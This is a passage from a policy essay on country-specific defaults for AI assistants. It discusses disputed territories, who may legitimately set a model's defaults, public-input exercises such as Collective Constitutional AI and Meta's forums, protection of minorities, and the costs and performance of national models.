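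The official accounts are close to what the two countries' state media already publish. They also fit the Daily Sabah columnist's view of national models, but applying that view here means presenting two contradictory accounts as true. This design also leaves the company without an answer for a user in Kenya, whose government doesn't claim the peninsula.

If an assistant states who claims what, both users get the same facts, including the strongest facts against their own government's position. They can still disagree about who ought to have Crimea, but each has an accurate description of what the other side believes. The design doesn't require them to agree or to write alike, so it largely avoids both dangers for a question like this. It is also close to what OpenAI's rule on objectivity requires, and to the notes that GPT-4 added to its answers in 2023. A developer would still have to check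 the answer in every language, as the peacekeeper test shows.

### Where stating the claims fails

In some countries, describing a rival claim could be illegal. Under an Indian law of 1961, anyone who publishes a map of India that differs from the official one risks six months in prison. Russia has punished public calls to violate its territorial integrity since 2014, and in 2017 a court in Crimea gave the journalist Mykola Semena a suspended sentence over an article that supported a blockade of the peninsula. Ukraine made it a crime in 2022 to justify Russia's aggression. As with bans on promoting homosexuality, a company would rely on prosecutors to distinguish reporting a claim from endorsing it.

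A company in that position could still attribute the official account. The assistant could say "Under Russian law, Crimea is part of Russia," which is true in both Moscow and Kyiv and does not take a side on whose territory Crimea is. It could add that it has left out other countries' positions for legal reasons. The user in Moscow would get less information but no false statement. This approach would fail if a law required the assistant to assert the claim as its own. The company would then have to leave the country or have the assistant refuse the question.

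Listing only the claims is also wrong when the evidence has settled the question. In 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. A Dutch court found in 2022 that separatist-held territory was the launch site of the missile, a Buk, and that the launcher had come from Russia. Russia denies involvement. An assistant that reported only what each government says would make a well-supported finding look like one opinion among several. Listing claims suits questions about who owns a territory because the claims are a large part of what there is to know. For questions about what happened, the assistant should also say what the evidence shows.

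An answer that contains only accurate claims can still be slanted by their order and emphasis. *ConsistencyAI* (2025), which tests whether models give different groups of users the same facts, found more variation on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict than on any other topic. Some answers differed mainly in which true facts they stressed.

The list can also leave people out. Crimean Tatars have a representative body, the Mejlis, which Russia banned in 2016. In the state media articles that Li and colleagues compared in 2026, Ukrainian outlets supplied 68% of the Ukrainian- and Russian-language facts about the Mejlis. An assistant that collected only governments' claims could miss what Crimean Tatars want, or present it as Ukraine's view.

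Some products need one answer. A delivery form has a single box for the country, with no room to explain a territorial dispute. An assistant that colours a map has to choose a colour for Crimea, though it can use hatching to show that the territory is disputed.

### Whether users come to disagree more

Like the audits of censorship, the studies of answers in different languages don't measure what users come to believe, a gap that Chupilkin acknowledges. To settle whether local assistants divide shared knowledge, researchers would have to find out whether users of different versions come to disagree more about facts.

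Dokdo/Takeshima would be a safer subject than Crimea. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers in South Korea and Japan either an assistant that gives their own government's account or one that tells volunteers in both countries who claims what. Six months later, they would ask who controls the islets (South Korea), whether Japan has proposed taking the dispute to the International Court of Justice (it has) and whether the court has ruled on it (it hasn't). They should ask separately who ought to own the islets, because a wider gap on that question would reflect a difference in opinion rather than knowledge.

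Suppose 80% of Koreans and 70% of Japanese with the shared account answered a factual question correctly, compared with 85% and 55% of those with the official accounts. The gap between the countries would be 10 points with the shared account and 30 with the official accounts, so the official accounts would have widened it by 20 points. With 1,000 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on that difference would be about 6 points. Adding a third group in each country with no assistant would show whether the shared account narrowed the gap that schools and newspapers had already created. The researchers could also ask everyone to write a short essay without help at the end, to see whether using the same assistant had made Koreans and Japanese write more alike.

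## Who may set a default for a country

Even if a local version of a model states every fact correctly and leaves nothing out, somebody still has to decide how it opens its answer to the daughter with the ageing mother. The company that built the model, the country's government, a representative sample of its people and the daughter herself can each claim the right to make that decision.

### The company and the user

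The company can claim the right to set a default because it built the model, people blame it when an answer does harm, and it can correct a bad default quickly. But responsibility for harm is a better argument for a veto than for a free choice of defaults. A company that will be blamed for a dangerous answer needs the power to refuse it, but that doesn't require deciding whether advice to Egyptians starts with siblings or with care homes.

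The main weakness of this claim is that the people affected didn't choose the company's staff. Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI says it is pleasantly surprised that they can often reach real consensus. But people who chose to work for the same company probably agree on a lot already, so their consensus is less reassuring to somebody in Lahore. Pourdavood, who found Claude's values closest to those of northern European and English-speaking countries, wants people from around the world to help write such documents.

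The public doesn't seem keen on leaving AI to companies either. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of seven countries, found that citizens tend to prefer public governance to private self-regulation. They also tend to prefer international to national approaches, so the result doesn't support leaving the decision to their own governments. The survey was about regulating AI in general, and people might answer differently about a chatbot's advice on families.

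The user's claim to change the answer she gets comes from autonomy. She knows her family and has to live with what she does. Within fixed limits, this claim is hard to dispute. But somebody else must already have chosen the default she changes.

### Elected and unelected governments

A government's claim to set a default comes from law and elections. The claim is strong for services the government already runs, such as the Estonian school app. It is weaker for the chatbots people use at home, because someone who voted for a party for its tax policy has not chosen how a chatbot talks about families. A law that parliament debated in public would have more authority here than a ministry's letter to OpenAI.

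The main problem with letting a government set the default is a conflict of interest. A government that sets a model's default on politics is deciding how the model describes that government. The conflict arises even with the mother's question, since a state that pays for care homes saves money when daughters provide the care instead.

An unelected government's laws are no evidence that its people agree with them, but some unelected governments do consult citizens. In the United Arab Emirates, the rulers appoint half of the 40 members of the Federal National Council and choose the voters who elect the other half. The council advises on laws but can't pass them.

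### Rawls's Law of Peoples

The American philosopher John Rawls argued in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that liberal democracies should treat some undemocratic countries as equals. He called a people "decent" if it doesn't attack others, respects basic human rights, follows an idea of the common good in its laws and consults the groups within it. Its officials have to let members of those groups object and answer them seriously. His example was an imaginary country, Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold the highest offices but people of other religions may worship freely. He thought democracies should not use sanctions or even subsidies to make Kazanistan more liberal, because a people that others refuse to respect grows resentful, and a decent society can reform itself.

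Kazanistan could plainly choose family care as its default. It is less clear whether it could also withhold information about gay rights by default. Rawls was willing to count Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration as human rights, but he left out Article 19, on freedom of expression and information. Yet people who don't know what the law does to them can hardly object to it, so the consultation he required seems to need some of that freedom.

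Real governments may not qualify as decent. In 2011, 133 Emiratis petitioned for a fully elected council with the power to legislate. Several signatories, including the blogger Ahmed Mansoor, later went to prison, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to answer dissent.

Rawls's critics think he defers too much even to Kazanistan. Kok-Chor Tan objects that liberals don't let groups at home deny their members equal rights, so they shouldn't accept it from a government abroad. Martha Nussbaum argues that Rawls treats peoples as if they were persons, which leaves a woman who rejects her country's hierarchy with no standing of her own. Allen Buchanan adds that Rawls imagined peoples as far more united than they are. The critics seem right about this, given how much people in one country disagree. But their view is awkward for AI, because if no foreign institution deserves deference until it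 is liberal, the staff of a few American companies end up deciding the defaults for much of the world.

Rawls was also writing about governments' foreign policy. He allowed private citizens to raise money to encourage reform abroad, so a company that gives people in Kazanistan the same full answer as everyone else doesn't obviously break his rules. But a company that supplies millions of people with information has more power than most private donors. His theory gives the company a reason to take into account the customs a people chooses, but no duty to withhold facts on a government's behalf.

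### What public-input exercises have changed

A representative sample's claim to set a default rests on consent, or something close to it. If 1,000 randomly chosen people accept a default after hearing the arguments, most of the country would probably accept it too. The main problem is that everyone else never agreed to be bound by the sample's decision, and nobody can vote the sample out. In Ireland, a convention of 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and a chairman dealt with this by only giving advice. In 2013, 79% of its members supported same-sex marriage, and in 2015, 62% of voters approved it.

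*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organization, asked 1,002 American adults in 2023 to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, irrelevant and hateful statements, which cut the total from 1,127 to 275. They then trained one model on the most widely supported statements and another on Anthropic's own principles, keeping everything else the same.

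About half of the ideas in the two sets of rules overlapped. The public's rules put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on them showed less bias than the other model in all nine categories of a stereotype test and did about equally well in language and maths. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer. This was a research model, but in 2024 Anthropic added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3.

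OpenAI's exercise in 2025 included people living in 19 countries, but all of them had to read English and about a third lived in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec, each person ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts, and OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, but guessing would score 50% if that figure counts pairs of answers. They differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

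OpenAI looked only for preferences that participants shared, so the method could not produce different defaults for different countries. The company mentions several defaults as a possibility for later. It didn't ask participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant. According to a summary in LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI changed its guidelines on political content but turned down tailored political content and erotica for adults, both of which participants wanted. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but it consulted participants without getting their consent to the result.

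The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues survey people in many more countries, and the project publishes the data to inform people who build and govern AI. *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports on the eighth round, which asked 1,041 people in 64 countries how the world should share the wealth that AI creates. That is an average of about 16 people per country, and a sample that small has a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points. Readers can therefore learn something about world opinion from the results, but very little about what Egyptians want.

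Meta's Community Alignment project has much larger national samples. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday prompt, participants chose between an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model, a balanced answer and two that leaned in opposite directions, such as traditional and secular. Preferences varied widely within every country. Nearly all the English answers from 21 models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and the answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

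In any vote on a model's answers, participants can choose only from the answers they are shown. When Zhang and colleagues had models write four answers to a prompt in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, included a traditional answer. Asking one model for four answers with "diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. The project produced a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons that any developer can train on, but Zhang and colleagues don't report a change to the default of Meta's own assistant.

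### Asking people whose perspective to use

No survey seems to have asked people outright whether AI should follow universal, national or personal rules. The closest is a forum that Meta and Stanford University held in October 2023 with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Over a weekend, participants read balanced briefings, discussed proposals in small video groups and questioned experts. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report what share approved each proposal about a chatbot's perspectives before and after the discussions:

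| A chatbot should draw on perspectives from | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International organizations, even against local or national views | 70% → 62% | 65% → 63% | 47% → 55% | 52% → 55% |
| The user's national organizations, whatever their human rights record | 54% → 44% | 28% → 30% | 35% → 34% | 35% → 39% |
| The user's national organizations, unless they conflict with human rights or marginalize groups | 53% → 61% | 58% → 70% | 60% → 68% | 51% → 62% |
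| The user's local organizations, whatever their human rights record | 46% → 46% | 25% → 27% | 33% → 29% | 33% → 41% |
| The user's local organizations, unless they conflict with human rights or marginalize groups | 58% → 57% | 57% → 68% | 55% → 64% | 50% → 63% |
| The country where the chatbot was made | 72% → 77% | 41% → 51% | 39% → 48% | 45% → 58% |
| The user's local media and national guidance, even against the maker's values | 67% → 62% | 68% → 71% | 69% → 75% | 58% → 64% |

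After the discussions, the human rights condition raised approval of national perspectives by 18 percentage points in Brazil and 40 in Germany. Chang and colleagues conclude that participants cared more about whether a perspective's source respected human rights and marginalized groups than about whether the perspective was local, national or international. The wording contributed to this result, since few people will say they want a chatbot to marginalize anyone.

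Participants could also approve several proposals at once. Majorities in all four countries approved both international perspectives and national perspectives with the condition, so the table doesn't show which they would choose when the two conflict, or who they think should make the choice.

Between 58% (Germany) and 83% (Brazil) of participants wanted chatbots to use people's online activity to personalize replies if users gave permission. Between 57% and 65% also wanted chatbots to prioritize standardized replies that don't rely on such data. These questions were at least as much about privacy as about values. Only about 9% of the people the polling firm first interviewed took part, so participants were probably more interested in AI than other people in their countries, even after weighting.

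### When a fair majority would harm a minority

Suppose a country assembles a fair sample of 1,000 people who can speak freely. Of these, 85% want advice about ageing parents to start with family care, and 80% want answers about gay rights to leave out support groups and legal help. No law requires either default.

| Who decides | Start with family care | Leave out support groups and legal help |
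|---|---|---|
| Company | Can adopt the custom at little cost to its principles | Can refuse, but may lose a government contract |
| Elected government | Probably follows the majority | Is tempted to follow the majority, though a court may stop it |
| Unelected government | Can follow the sample or ignore it | Can impose the omission whatever the sample wants |
| Sample | Adopts the custom | Adopts the omission, unless the process protects the minority |
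| User | Can say that she wants paid care instead | Can ask for what is missing only if she suspects that something is |

Huang and colleagues tried to protect minorities with a score called group-aware consensus. They sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, then multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement with each statement. A statement with 90% support in one group and 40% in the other scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The cut-off was about 0.72, so the larger group couldn't outvote the smaller one.

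*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority", which is a fair description for small minorities. Suppose 5% of each group is gay and opposes the omission, while everyone else supports it. The omission scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and passes easily. If gay people formed a third group, it would score 0. The formula protects a minority only if it is large enough, and votes distinctively enough, for the sorting to identify it as a group. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) similarly warns that training one model on everyone's pooled preferences risks "algorithmic erasure" of minority views.

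Majority support does more to justify assuming the custom than leaving out a support group's telephone number. A daughter who disagrees with the custom can correct the assumption, and the people who voted for it will get the same assumption when they ask about their own mothers. A majority that votes to leave out the number gives up nothing it expects to need, and the person who does need it may never learn that it exists. The omission also makes the vote harder to reverse, because the minority loses some of the information it would need to change people's minds.

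Supporters of the omission can argue that everybody accepts some withholding, since most people would probably want a model to refuse to explain suicide methods. But that rule protects whoever asks, and there is evidence of the harm. A majority that believes homosexuality corrupts the young will claim the same for its own rule, so the company has to consider the evidence of harm as well as the vote. Human rights law limits what majorities may do in any case.

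A vote for a custom that left the care to daughters alone would also justify much less, because the burden would again fall on one group.

### What a national process would need

The participants have to be free to say what they think. According to Meta, its 2024 forum had 887 participants in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, so a company can recruit a sample under an unelected government. But they discussed how AI agents should interact with users. Saudis discussing gay rights on video with eight or nine strangers would have strong reason to say what is safe rather than what they think.

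Researchers can partly get around this with a list experiment. Half the respondents see several harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list plus one sensitive statement. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.7, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has had to admit it. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in China in a 2024 study. Support for the Communist Party was above 90% when they asked directly and between 50% and 70% in the list experiments. A company that finds a gap like that shouldn't treat the direct answers as consent.

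List experiments can't replace discussion, though, and talking to a chatbot may not either. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, and most discussed policy proposals that earlier groups of citizens had debated. Their opinions tended to move in the same direction as in those debates. But the debates had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, and the chatbots didn't narrow it at all.

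Minorities can be outvoted, so they need protection before the vote. The organizers could rule out defaults that withhold legal or safety information from one group. They should also recruit extra members of the groups that a proposal affects, because a sample of 1,000 might include only 50 gay people, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points. Some of them will not want to identify themselves. Where recruiting them is too dangerous, the result will not include their views, which is a reason not to act on it.

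The organizers should publish the questions, the answer options, the votes and the reasons for rejecting any proposal. Huang and colleagues released their participants' votes, so anyone can check how a different cut-off would have changed the result. The default should also expire, perhaps after three years, and residents should have a way to demand an earlier review, because public opinion may change after the sample is surveyed.

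### What evidence could settle

Some of this dispute is about facts. In a country where people can speak freely, such as Brazil, a developer could have its own staff, a ministry and a sample of citizens each write a default for the same 20 questions. Other Brazilians would then compare the resulting answers without knowing who had written each default. If they couldn't tell the defaults apart, or liked the company's best, there would be little practical reason to take the decision away from the company. A second sample of citizens should independently write its own defaults, because if two fair samples wrote very different ones, neither could claim to speak for Brazil.

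Experiments can't settle whether respect is owed first to peoples or to individuals. Someone who believes that a people may preserve its own moral character can accept that the omission harms gay residents and still think 80% support is enough to justify it. But even 99% support would not persuade someone who believes that everyone is entitled to know the laws they live under and where to get help with them.

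## What each option costs

Even a country whose people agree on a default needs somebody to pay for building it, testing it and checking it again whenever the model changes. Developers publish little about what localization costs them. Albergotti, for example, reports that OpenAI finds retraining ChatGPT for one country too expensive, but gives no price for the UAE version. The options still differ in where their costs arise:

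| Option | Building | Testing and legal review | Each new release | A mistake affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One default | One set of rules | Every language | One set of tests | Users everywhere |
| Country-specific default | Instructions or training data for each country | Every country, in its main languages | Every country's tests | One country, where fewer outsiders may notice |
| Deference to local law | Filters and notices | Lawyers in each country | Tests of every filter | People who lose lawful information, or a company that breaks the law |
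| User choice | Settings and limits | Many combinations of settings | Tests of settings and limits | Users who chose that setting |
| National model | A whole model, or further training of one | The country's own testers and lawyers | A decision about whether to retrain | Everyone who relies on it |

A single default saves less on legal fees than it seems to, because a company that operates in 60 countries and intends to obey their laws has to know those laws even if its model gives the same advice about ageing mothers in all of them.

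### Why developers adapt a shared model

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model in 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars. If each model cost $300 million, separate models for 60 countries would cost $18 billion, and the next generation of models would soon make them outdated.

Adapting a finished model takes far less computing than training a new one because the finished model already has its languages and general knowledge. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that training the smaller Apertus model to follow its charter took two hours on 128 AI chips (GPUs), or 256 GPU-hours. The larger model's original training took about 6 million GPU-hours, according to Hernández-Cano and colleagues. In proportion to its size, the smaller model would have needed about 690,000, so the charter training added roughly 0.04%.

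Those two hours don't include most of the human work. The team rewrote its instructions by hand over successive runs and had to choose which model would judge Apertus's answers. Apertus followed the charter better when it judged its own answers than when Qwen judged them (a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4%), but its maths performance fell by about 3%, so the team chose Qwen. A ministry might likewise have to choose between a model that matches its values more closely and one that is better at helping with homework.

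A developer could instead train a reward model, which scores answers the way a chosen group of people would. Training a separate one for every country is expensive because people in each country first have to compare thousands of answers. Meta's Community Alignment project collected 233,319 comparisons in five countries, or about 47,000 per country. At that rate, 60 countries would need 2.8 million comparisons, which would take 140,000 hours if each took three minutes. A new model whose answers were very different might require new comparisons.

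Dao-Sy and colleagues propose a method that avoids this expense but needs more computation, because it puts each dilemma to the model ten times, using five prompts, each with two orders of the answer options.

### An illustrative testing budget

Suppose a developer wants to test 200 contested topics in 5 phrasings each, or 1,000 prompts. The table is a hypothetical example based on five minutes of reviewer time per conversation.

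| What the developer tests | Conversations per release | Hours to read all | Hours to read 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One default in 40 languages | 40,000 | 3,333 | 167 |
| 60 country defaults in 3 languages each | 180,000 | 15,000 | 750 |
| One shared test in 40 languages, plus 40 topics on which the 60 defaults differ | 76,000 | 6,333 | 317 |
| One default and nine preset perspectives in 40 languages | 400,000 | 33,333 | 1,667 |

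If running and automatically grading each conversation cost 2 cents, testing the 60 country defaults would cost $3,600. Paying reviewers $30 an hour to read every conversation would cost $450,000. The tests would have to be repeated for each release, so five releases a year would bring the cost of reading to $2.25 million. A model's answers to the same question can also vary, and asking every question five times, as Pourdavood did, would multiply the number of conversations by five.

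The third row shows how a developer could save money by testing each country only on the topics where its default differs. But a change on one topic can shift answers on another, so the developer would still need to spot-check the other topics. User choice is the hardest option to test because nine preset perspectives require more conversations than 60 countries do, and no test can cover everything people might type into a free-text setting.

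More versions also mean more faults to manage. If each version had an independent 1% chance of a serious fault at each release, a company with 60 versions would have at least one to repair after about 45% of releases. A single default would have a serious fault in only 1% of releases, but it would affect every country at once. If every country had the same number of users, the expected share of users affected would be 1% in both cases.

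### What still needs local reviewers

Automated testing removes most of the work of repeating tests for each version. A program can put the same prompts to every version, count refusals, check that a notice appears when content is left out for legal reasons, and flag facts missing from one country's answer. vgaraujov's *Local Knowledge at a Price* used one model to grade four others on a set of 104,847 questions about Latin America, far more than a small team could mark by hand.

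Someone still has to check whether the results make sense. In the same comparison, Google's Gemma 4 scored about 21% on a medical exam, which is worse than guessing, and vgaraujov attributes the low score to a fault in the test.

A program can also confirm that an Egyptian answer lists the available care services. It is less reliable at judging whether the advice would start a quarrel with the daughter's brothers, or whether police still enforce an old law. If residents made 400 blind comparisons in each of 60 countries, at five minutes per comparison, the reviews would take 2,000 hours. A developer could do this once a year and rely on automated tests in between.

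Badly designed human review can waste that money. South Korea's competition for a national model gives benchmarks 40% of the marks, expert review 35% and user tests 25%. In August 2026 the startup Motif came first on benchmarks but last with both experts and users, and the government eliminated it. *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) points out that the user tests weren't blind and that experts scored things like "future plans". Motif's low scores from experts and users are therefore weak evidence that the benchmarks missed a fault in its model.

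### What national models cost

Published figures for national models cover different things, so they are hard to compare directly:

| Project | How the developers work | Published figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latam-GPT | Further training of Meta's Llama | $550,000 | Meta's own training costs; a $4.5 million supercomputer for later versions |
| Apertus 1.0, larger version | Training from scratch at public institutions | About 6 million GPU-hours | Failures, downtime and salaries |
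| Motif 3 | Training from scratch at a startup | About $15 million of computing, including experiments | Salaries and data |
| South Korea's competition | State support for several teams | About $350 million | A separate purchase of 13,000 chips for about $1.1 billion |

The Latam-GPT figure comes from an AFP report published by SpaceDaily, and IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* gives the price of the supercomputer. Both Korean budget figures come from Kan and colleagues, and the OECD lists the chip purchase.

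Latam-GPT was cheap partly because its training was short. By a common estimate, training takes six calculations per weight for each token of text, or about 1.3 × 10²³ for Latam-GPT's 70 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. That is roughly 2% of the 6.7 × 10²⁴ that Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate for the larger Apertus model. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, Apertus's 6 million GPU-hours would cost $12 million to $18 million, close to the figure for Motif.

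*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Brazil or Mexico could train a useful model from scratch for $8 million to $14 million on Nvidia's H100 chips, or $19 million to $32 million on older ones. The estimate is probably too low, because it covers equipment and electricity but not salaries or data, and it assumes that each H100 works about three and a half times as fast as the chips used to train Apertus did in practice.

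All these sums are small compared with what frontier developers spend. South Korea's whole competition costs about as much as training one frontier model. Motif had 768 advanced chips, while Woodward and Rogoyski count about 550,000 in Colossus 2, the data centre that Elon Musk's AI company uses. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite projections, based partly on a consultancy's estimates, that a frontier model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that South Korea plans to spend 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) on a separate frontier programme from March 2027. If the projections are right, that would pay for one to three such models.

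Matching an older model keeps getting cheaper because better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability about every eight months. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined country can always build a model as capable as last year's.

### How far national models lag

IT之家's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分* reports results from December 2, 2026, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests of general ability. The main Korean models scored between 8 and 14, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 66. South Korea's government had claimed that its free public chatbot, due on December 15, reached 90% of the performance of paid foreign services. That might be true for everyday questions, which are much easier than the index. An industry source wanted the government to publish its method.

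A more encouraging August report, OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*, says the gap between the best Korean model and the best in the world had narrowed from 19 points to 16 on an older version of the index. But the best Korean model was made by Motif, which was not among the teams that kept state support. The next Korean model scored about ten points lower, so the gap for the supported teams was closer to 26.

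Foreign models outperformed Korean ones even in Korean when researchers at Seoul National University tested them on 9,396 questions, 서 (2026) reports in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*. The foreign models came first in all seven areas, with leads ranging from 3.7 percentage points in basic science to 23.6 in common sense and context. The researchers used older Korean models, so the current gap may be smaller.

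Apertus compares better with Qwen on some multilingual tests than on general knowledge. Before post-training, the larger Apertus 1.5 model scored 43.8% on a hard knowledge test, while an open Qwen model less than half its size scored 78.0%. On a group of multilingual tests, the smaller Apertus averaged 49.5% and a similar Qwen model averaged 48.3%.

Latam-GPT's extra training seems to have slightly improved its knowledge of local culture but made its general performance much worse. In vgaraujov's tests, it answered 39.5% of questions about Latin American culture correctly, compared with 37.6% for Meta's version of Llama. On a general test in Spanish, it scored 45.8% and Llama scored 61.5%. Gemma 4, which is less than half Latam-GPT's size, scored 82.9% on the general test but only 31.3% on local culture. vgaraujov suggests that the collected texts may be more valuable than the model.

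Some developers report better results. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that its model, Soofi S, beats every European national model it was compared with and performs about as well as strong open models of its size. *Thomson* (2026) reports that further training made a very large Qwen model competitive with frontier models on legal tasks. No independent group seems to have confirmed either claim. If Thomson's results hold up, building on a strong foreign model can narrow the gap, at least in one specialized field.

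Weaker models can also be slow to run. According to IT之家, the Korean model Solar Pro 4 took an average of 50 minutes per task, compared with 6.8 minutes for similar models.

### Who pays

Small countries pay the most per person for a local version, because much of the work is the same whatever the population. If a local version cost $1 million a year, that would be about 73 cents per resident in Estonia and less than a tenth of a cent in India. Estonia's €2 million tender for its school app, which covers some 20,000 students, comes to at most about €100 per student.

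Many countries may therefore get no local version. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries, including data centres as well as models. The World Economic Forum finds that over 60 countries have published AI strategies, but only a handful have backed them with their own computing power. Even Dao-Sy and colleagues' cheap method needs World Values Survey data, which covers about 66 countries and territories. Neighbours can share the cost, as the 15 countries behind Latam-GPT do, but Levy Daniel notes that CENIA has not said how it will fund the project in future. She also asks how long contributors would keep working if they are volunteers.

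User settings shift some of the burden from companies to users. If a million people each spent one minute answering questions about their preferences, they would spend 16,667 hours in total, longer than it would take to read all 180,000 test conversations. People who have to reveal a dangerous preference to get a complete answer also lose some privacy.

If a company refuses a government's demands because they conflict with its own rules, it can lose the market, and residents can lose the service. Large countries can threaten a bigger loss than small ones, so a company that refuses Malta might still give in to India. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which makes withdrawing less attractive. A company that accepts the demands can also lose users, who may switch to open models. To compare the two losses, outsiders would need to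 know how much the company earns in each country and how many users would leave.
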